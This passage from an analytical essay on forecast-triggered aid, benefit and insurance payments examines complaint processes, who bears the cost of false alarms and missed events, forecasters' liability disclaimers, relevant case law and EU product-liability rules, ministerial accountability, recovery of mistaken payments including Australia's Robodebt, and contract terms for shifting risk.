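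People who receive nothing also need a reason. A text message could give the station (Morpeth), the average temperature of its coldest week (0.4°C) and the temperature required for payment (0°C or below). A resident could then see whether to question the station or the reading. If the trigger was met but DWP's records showed the person in work, the message could give that as the reason. In Madhya Pradesh, farmers did not know whom to ask about their satellite-based claims.

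The deadline should depend on the type of complaint. People challenging a reading could have perhaps 30 days from publication, because the data already exist. The three days allowed by Kenya's smart contract were too few for herders to find out about a mistake and get help. People left off a list need longer, since they may learn of the payment only from neighbours. The scheme also needs a deadline for replying, because even Malawi's successful dispute over its drought insurance took months. A complaint made on time should pause the time limit for payment, so that a slow reply cannot defeat it.

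When an error affects a whole area, one resident, a village council or an MP should be able to challenge the reading on behalf of everyone there. If the challenge succeeds, the scheme should pay all the affected households without requiring further claims. Complaints about the list can be handled individually unless the reviewer finds a fault that also affects other people.

Finally, the scheme needs money to correct errors. A fund that pays 10,000 households $100 each could set aside another $20,000, enough for 200 households wrongly left off the list. That reserve would be far too small if a false reading had excluded a second district of the same size, which would need $1 million. The fund would have to arrange that money in advance with a donor or insurer.

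Corrections also raise the average cost if recipients keep mistaken payments. Suppose reading errors wrongly trigger a $1 million payment in 2% of seasons and wrongly block one in another 2%. Without corrections, these errors cancel out in the long-run budget. If the program pays the people who wrongly missed out and lets the others keep their money, it spends an average of $20,000 more per season.

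## Who bears the cost of a wrong forecast

The type of scheme largely determines who pays that extra $20,000. Whoever funds the payments normally bears the cost of a false alarm. When a forecast misses an event, the people affected bear the loss, and the funder often saves money.

| | False alarm | Missed event |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Gains the payment and normally keeps it, but may lose by acting on the forecast, for example by harvesting early | Bears the damage alone; also loses the premium if it bought the policy itself |
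| Government | Benefit: pays the full cost from taxes. Its own policy: receives a payout it did not need | Benefit: saves the payment. Its own policy: loses the premium and still faces the relief bill |
| Insurer and reinsurer | Pay the claim in the shares their contract sets, and may recover the cost through later premiums | Keep the premium and pay nothing |
| Donor | Aid fund: must replace the money. Subsidised policy: may face a higher premium later | Aid fund: the money stays available, but an emergency appeal may follow. Subsidised policy: loses the premium |
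| Forecast provider | Normally pays nothing | Normally pays nothing |

### Following $1 million through each scheme

A false alarm that sends $100 to each of 10,000 households costs $1 million. If the payment is a state benefit, taxpayers bear that cost. If it comes from an aid fund, the donors bear it, and so do the people the fund would otherwise have helped. Even a fund that never has a false alarm bears some of this cost, because, as Pople and Coll-Black point out, money set aside for a possible disaster can't go to development projects in the meantime.

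If the households hold insurance policies, the insurer usually shares the cost with a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. On $1 million of claims, an insurer that covers the first $400,000 would leave the reinsurer to pay the other $600,000. Premiums already cover the false alarms the companies expect, so the companies lose money only if there are more than that, and usually only until they can raise premiums.

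When the same policy misses a disaster, the households are $1 million short and the companies keep the premiums. An insurer therefore has a financial reason to tolerate an index that is too low. This is a good argument against letting the insurer calculate the index alone, as the state-owned insurer in West Bengal does.

Ordinary insurance also leaves some losses unpaid, but Clyde & Co's *Parametric Insurance Paper* observes that the reason, such as an exclusion or a limit in the policy, is usually easier to see. The law firm considers it especially important to reduce basis risk for inexperienced customers and first-time buyers. They are the most likely to hold a subsidised drought or heat policy.

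When a government buys the policy, families have no contract with the insurer, so after a missed event, as in Malawi, only the government can dispute the result. After a false alarm, the treasury receives the money, and families gain only if officials pass it on.

An aid fund can also run short of money if too many forecasts reach their thresholds in one year. By 15 November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks, including some still under development. If each activates once every three to five years, they would cost an average of $25 million to $42 million a year. CERF had paid out almost $38 million that year. If all the frameworks activated in the same year, they would cost about 30% of the $410 million CERF expected to receive in 2025, its lowest income in a decade.

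OCHA has hired a broker to explore insurance against a year of extreme losses. Donors would pay the premium and an insurer would cover those losses. The insurer would want to know how many frameworks rely on the same forecasting model, because one fault in that model could set off several false alarms at once.

### What forecasters promise

Forecast providers usually bear none of the cost of a wrong forecast because they exclude liability when they supply the data. Google describes WeatherNext, its family of AI weather models, as experimental and tells users to "never rely on WeatherNext as a sole source of information". Users are responsible for what they do with the forecasts.

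The June 2025 version of Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* required anyone publishing results based on the live forecasts to state that the data were "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". It capped Google's total liability at $500, even for its own negligence, which would replace five of the 10,000 missing $100 payments. The households could not claim this money under the terms, which gave rights only to Google and the user.

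These terms cover weather forecasts but not the river forecasts on Flood Hub. According to Google Research's *Flood forecasting resources*, automated access to the river forecasts is mainly for non-commercial use, under a standard Creative Commons licence. That licence excludes warranties and, as far as the law allows, liability. An insurer selling flood policies based on the forecasts would probably need a separate agreement.

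Google nevertheless encourages aid organisations to use its flood forecasts. Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* reports that the company's charitable arm gave GiveDirectly and the International Rescue Committee money in 2024 to help deliver cash to 7,500 people in Nigeria. Once a company funds payments that depend on its model, it could at least promise to warn the charities before changing the model, even if it reasonably refuses to insure every user of a free service.

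ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation, but its terms are similar. Under *Use of data accessed via this service*, which governs its open data, ECMWF "does not accept any liability whatsoever for any error or omission". Disputes go to arbitration in London, and ECMWF keeps the legal immunities that its member states have granted it. The terms of a separate service, the ECMWF Data Store, make exceptions for deliberate or grossly negligent breaches and for injury. Neither exception would cover an ordinary mistake that cost a family $100.

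Full liability would protect the families better, but there is an economic case for these exclusions. If 100 schemes use the same free forecast and each misses a $1 million payment once every ten years, a provider liable for every missed payment would owe an average of $10 million a year. It would have to withdraw the forecast or charge each scheme at least $100,000 a year, and donors and taxpayers would end up paying much of that.

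In *Someone to Blame*, Klein (2003) reports that lawyers advised an Illinois state agency to avoid weather prediction because it might be sued. Klein also gives the opposing argument that the threat of lawsuits makes professionals more careful. Both arguments are consistent with a rule that makes a provider pay for careless work, such as feeding a model data from a broken instrument, but not for every wrong forecast.

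### The fishermen and the broken buoy

Public forecasters may have legal protection even without a disclaimer. The best-known American example is *Brown v. United States* (1986), from the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. In November 1980 two lobster boats left Massachusetts after the National Weather Service forecast good weather. A storm with winds above 70 knots then developed over the fishing grounds, and four men died.

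A weather buoy in the area had been sending erratic wind readings since September, and the government had stopped passing them to its forecasters. Two buoys intended to replace it had drifted away. The trial judge found that the government should have repaired the buoy, and that accurate readings would have let the forecasters warn the boats in time. Klein puts the damages at $1.25 million.

The appeal court reversed the award without deciding whether the forecasters had been careless. US law does not allow people to sue the federal government over choices left to an agency's discretion. The judges held that this rule covers decisions about how much to spend on a weather service, including on buoys. They reasoned that otherwise any expert could persuade a court that the government should have bought more instruments or a better computer. The same reasoning would probably protect a public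 weather service that chose a cheaper AI model.

The court distinguished the case from one in which the government had let a lighthouse go dark while still listing it as working. A false statement of fact can create a danger, whereas a forecast is only a prediction. By that reasoning, someone harmed by a gauge that reports a false river level has a stronger case than someone harmed by a wrong river forecast. But Klein notes that the US government has not agreed to be sued for misrepresentation either, so the claim could still fail.

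The fishermen's families also argued that the government should have announced that it had stopped using the buoy's wind data. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit rejected this argument too, because the decision not to publish changes to the forecasting system was discretionary. An insurer or aid fund in the US therefore can't assume that a public forecaster must tell it about a model update.

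Later rulings have followed the same approach. The US Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* cites a 2001 decision that protected the weather service after it failed to warn of dangerous currents. The rules are different in Britain, where people can sue government bodies for negligence but would first have to show that the Met Office owed them a duty of care.

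Private companies don't share the government's immunity, but they have also won lawsuits over forecasts. Klein describes a man who drowned after The Weather Channel had forecast no bad weather. The court dismissed the $10 million claim, partly because he had no contract with the broadcaster. When Klein wrote, no reported case had involved a private forecaster and a paying client. Klein expected courts to ask whether the forecaster had met the normal standard of the profession, which using untested software with serious errors might breach. A company that sells an AI forecast to an insurer therefore has more reason to worry about being sued than one that publishes it free.

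### Why a missed payment rarely leads to damages

If the trigger was met and the money didn't arrive, the household can demand the payment. But if a wrong forecast kept the index below the threshold, the scheme owes nothing under its own rule, and the household would have to seek damages from the forecaster or the designers, which is much harder.

A claimant would need to prove that a careful forecast would have triggered the payment. Suppose the threshold is a forecast river flow of 3,000 cubic metres per second, and the model forecast 2,800 after its operator used a faulty rain reading. If the correct reading would have produced a forecast of 2,950, the mistake made no difference to the payment, even if the river then reached 3,500.

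The loss is also purely financial, and courts are wary of claims for such losses. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, which discusses a statement by a group of English legal experts, distinguishes physical harm from economic harm, such as a company's loss after an AI model wrongly predicts a commodity price. Without a contract, a claimant in England normally has to show that the defendant assumed responsibility towards them for that kind of loss. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to people who relied on its published accounts when buying shares. A forecast published for everyone is hard to distinguish from published accounts.

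The EU's new Product Liability Directive will not fill this gap. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. But a payout that never arrives is a pure economic loss, and the text published by the Council of the EU states that such loss should not by itself trigger liability. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, after a correction to the text, the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, not after 9 December.

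A family might have a stronger claim if the failure led to physical damage. The directive covers injury, including lost income, and damage to property that a person does not use exclusively for work. The Council of the EU adds that a court should consider whether a warning device, such as a smoke alarm, failed to go off. If a flood-warning app gave no warning and water ruined a family's furniture, the family could argue that the app was defective. A disclaimer would not make a defective product safe. The directive would not cover a farmer who lost a commercial crop, or a government or charity.

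Even the family's claim could depend on whether the law treats a forecast differently from the model that produced it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that information such as media content is not a product under the directive. So a court might accept that an AI weather model is a product but treat the river level it predicts as information. Neither side can be sure until a court decides. Families in Nigeria or Bangladesh would usually have to rely on their own country's law anyway.

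The date a model reached the market will also matter. The Council of the EU treats a substantial software update as a new product, so an old model could come under the directive after an update. Member states also have to write the rules into national law. Reed Smith counted only three that had done so by August 2026, and in early December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

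Another European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with claims outside product law. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, leaving such claims to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

British product law currently offers even less. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the experts' conclusion that strict liability generally applies only where AI is built into a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has proposed extending it to software. The consultation ends on 14 January 2027, according to the commission's *Product liability*. Legal 500 expects a final report late that year, after which the government would have to decide whether to legislate.

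### Whether a minister can answer for a trigger

A family that receives nothing because of a wrong forecast may find that no one accepts responsibility. The agency can say it applied the rule correctly, the officials who wrote the rule can blame the forecast, and the model's maker can say it told users not to rely on the model. All three replies may be true, but the family still doesn't get its money.

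One response is that the minister who adopted the trigger is accountable for its results and for the choice of model. The Cold Weather Payment shows that this can work, since complaints from MPs have led DWP to change which weather stations it uses for some areas.

A minister can answer only from the information officials collect. DWP does not publish figures on false alarms or assess what station changes save, so MPs still can't judge the error rate Andrew Smith asked about in 1992.

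Ministers have less control over an insurance policy they buy. Critics could fairly fault Malawi's ministers for buying drought cover that gave them no set procedure for getting a review, but the ministers could not correct the insurer's model themselves.

Many aid funds have no minister in charge. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approves the Central Emergency Response Fund's frameworks but doesn't answer to a parliament that the recipients elect. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts unless it waives that protection. A family left out of a UN scheme has to rely on the agency's complaints process or on the influence of the family's own government.

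Where there is a minister, the fair test is whether the trigger performed as the minister said it would. Suppose the minister announces that about 30% of activations will be false alarms. Three or more false alarms in the first eight activations would be unremarkable, with a chance of about 45%. Six or more would have a chance of only about 1%, so the minister should have to explain what went wrong. Judging every payment separately would encourage ministers to set a very high threshold, as strict audit rules can also do.

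To pass that test, the minister needs to know the expected rates of false alarms and missed events, which model version is running and when it will change. Officials also have to report the damage in places where the scheme paid nothing. The contract with the forecaster has to give officials access to past forecasts, because the public terms do not guarantee that access.

The minister also needs the power to act on this information, because otherwise they can be blamed for a bad trigger but do little about it. They need to be able to change the threshold between seasons, switch to a backup source when a model fails, and pay people outside the rule when there is clear evidence of a missed event. Payments outside the rule require money. They also require published conditions, because ministers might otherwise use them to reward their own supporters.

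Even full political accountability doesn't automatically compensate anyone. A minister may resign over a failed scheme while the households it missed are still waiting for money. In Britain, the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate poor administration and recommend compensation, but the government can refuse to pay.

### Recovering money paid by mistake

When a scheme pays on a forecast and the forecast reaches the threshold, the scheme owes the money even if the hazard never came. A payout on a false alarm is therefore not a mistaken payment in the legal sense. Mistaken payments happen when someone uses data from the wrong station, misplaces a decimal point or pays a person who was never eligible.

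In many legal systems, a payer can ask for the return of money paid out because of a wrong forecast. Someone who has spent it in good faith may have a defence, but this often fails if they spent it on food or rent that they would have bought anyway. The defence therefore gives weak protection to poor families, who are likely to have spent a flood payment on those things.

British benefit law gives Cold Weather Payment recipients more protection. Under the Social Security Administration Act 1992, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can generally recover a payment only if someone misrepresented or failed to disclose a relevant fact. In a case brought by the Child Poverty Action Group, the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that DWP could not avoid this kind of limit by using the general law on mistaken payments. Parliament then let DWP recover overpaid Universal Credit even when the department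 caused the mistake, but it did not extend that power to Cold Weather Payments.

Recovering the money may not be worth the cost. If it costs £15 to pursue each £25 payment and half the recipients repay, the department spends £15 to get back an average of £12.50. Pursuing repayment also frightens people who did nothing wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not involve weather or AI, is a warning about calculating welfare debts automatically. From 2015, the government compared welfare records with people's annual income from tax data, which it often spread evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits only in the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system could calculate a debt that the person did not owe.

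The government expected recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, when the agency claiming the money should have had to prove that they owed it. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on this averaging was invalid. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

In 2021 the court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

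A hazard scheme could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose an agency reruns its flood model after the season, finds that a village should not have qualified, and asks every family to repay $100 or prove that its house flooded. Families without photographs could lose money they were entitled to, and they are much less able than the agency to check the model.

### Contract terms that would move the risk

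The general law leaves most of these losses with whoever suffers them, so a scheme can shift them only through its contracts. The terms below would stop households from paying for mistakes they could neither see nor prevent, though they would not make forecasts more accurate.

The forecaster should give notice before it changes the model. Suppose an insurer charges $135,000 a year for a policy with a 10% chance each year of paying out $1 million. If an update raises that chance to 15%, the average annual payout becomes $150,000 and the insurer loses money on average. If the chance falls to 5%, the buyers still pay $135,000 for cover worth an average of $50,000. Three months' notice, with a hindcast from the new version, would let both sides reset the threshold. The contract could also name a backup index to use for the rest of the season if an update can't wait.

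In its 2025 terms, Google committed only to try to give reasonable notice before changing or withdrawing the live data, so a scheme would have to negotiate a firmer promise. The insurer and the buyer both benefit from the notice, so they could split the provider's fee. For an aid fund, the donor would pay the fee as a running cost.

The contract should also secure access to archived forecasts. ECMWF's open-data platform keeps its AI forecasts for up to four days, which is too short for a family that complains a month later. A copy of the relevant figures can take up less than one megabyte a day, since an ensemble of 51 members with 15 daily values for each of 100 places comes to 76,500 numbers. ECMWF's licence allows users to keep copies, and Google now releases its weather forecasts under a similar licence once the data are an hour old. The scheme's sponsor should pay for storage and have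 someone independent hold a second copy.

One party has to be responsible for calculation errors, normally the company or agency that downloads the forecast, computes the index and compares it with the threshold. It would pay if it used the wrong place, date or model version, but not if it correctly processed a forecast that turned out to be wrong. If a calculation error wrongly blocked a $1 million payment once in 100 years, the average cost would be $10,000 a year, and insurance with the usual 35% added would cost $13,500 a year. The calculating party would buy this insurance and include the cost in its fee, so the sponsor or policyholders would ultimately pay. If a UN body does the calculation, the fund should promise to correct errors with its own money, because families can't rely on suing the UN.

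The reinsurance contract needs to match these terms. Otherwise an insurer might correct an error and pay the households, and the reinsurer might then refuse its share because the original index did not require a payout. That would give the insurer a strong reason to resist corrections. The reinsurer will charge for covering corrections, and the insurer will add that cost to the premium.

When an event is missed without any calculation error, the household's compensation can only come from a reserve. Donors would have to finance this reserve for an aid fund, and taxpayers for a benefit. For insurance, compensating missed losses cost an average of 3 a year per policyholder in the earlier example. If the insurer had to cover a fifth of this, or 0.6, and a donor or the state covered the other 2.4, the insurer would no longer keep everything it saves when an event is missed. It would probably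 add some of the 0.6 to the premium, but it would also have a reason to improve the index.

Finally, the contract should rule out recovering money from recipients unless they committed fraud. The insurer, fund or government that paid would bear the loss at first, then claim it from the calculating party if that party had caused the error. The message sent with the payment should tell recipients about this protection, so that they are not afraid to spend the money before the flood.
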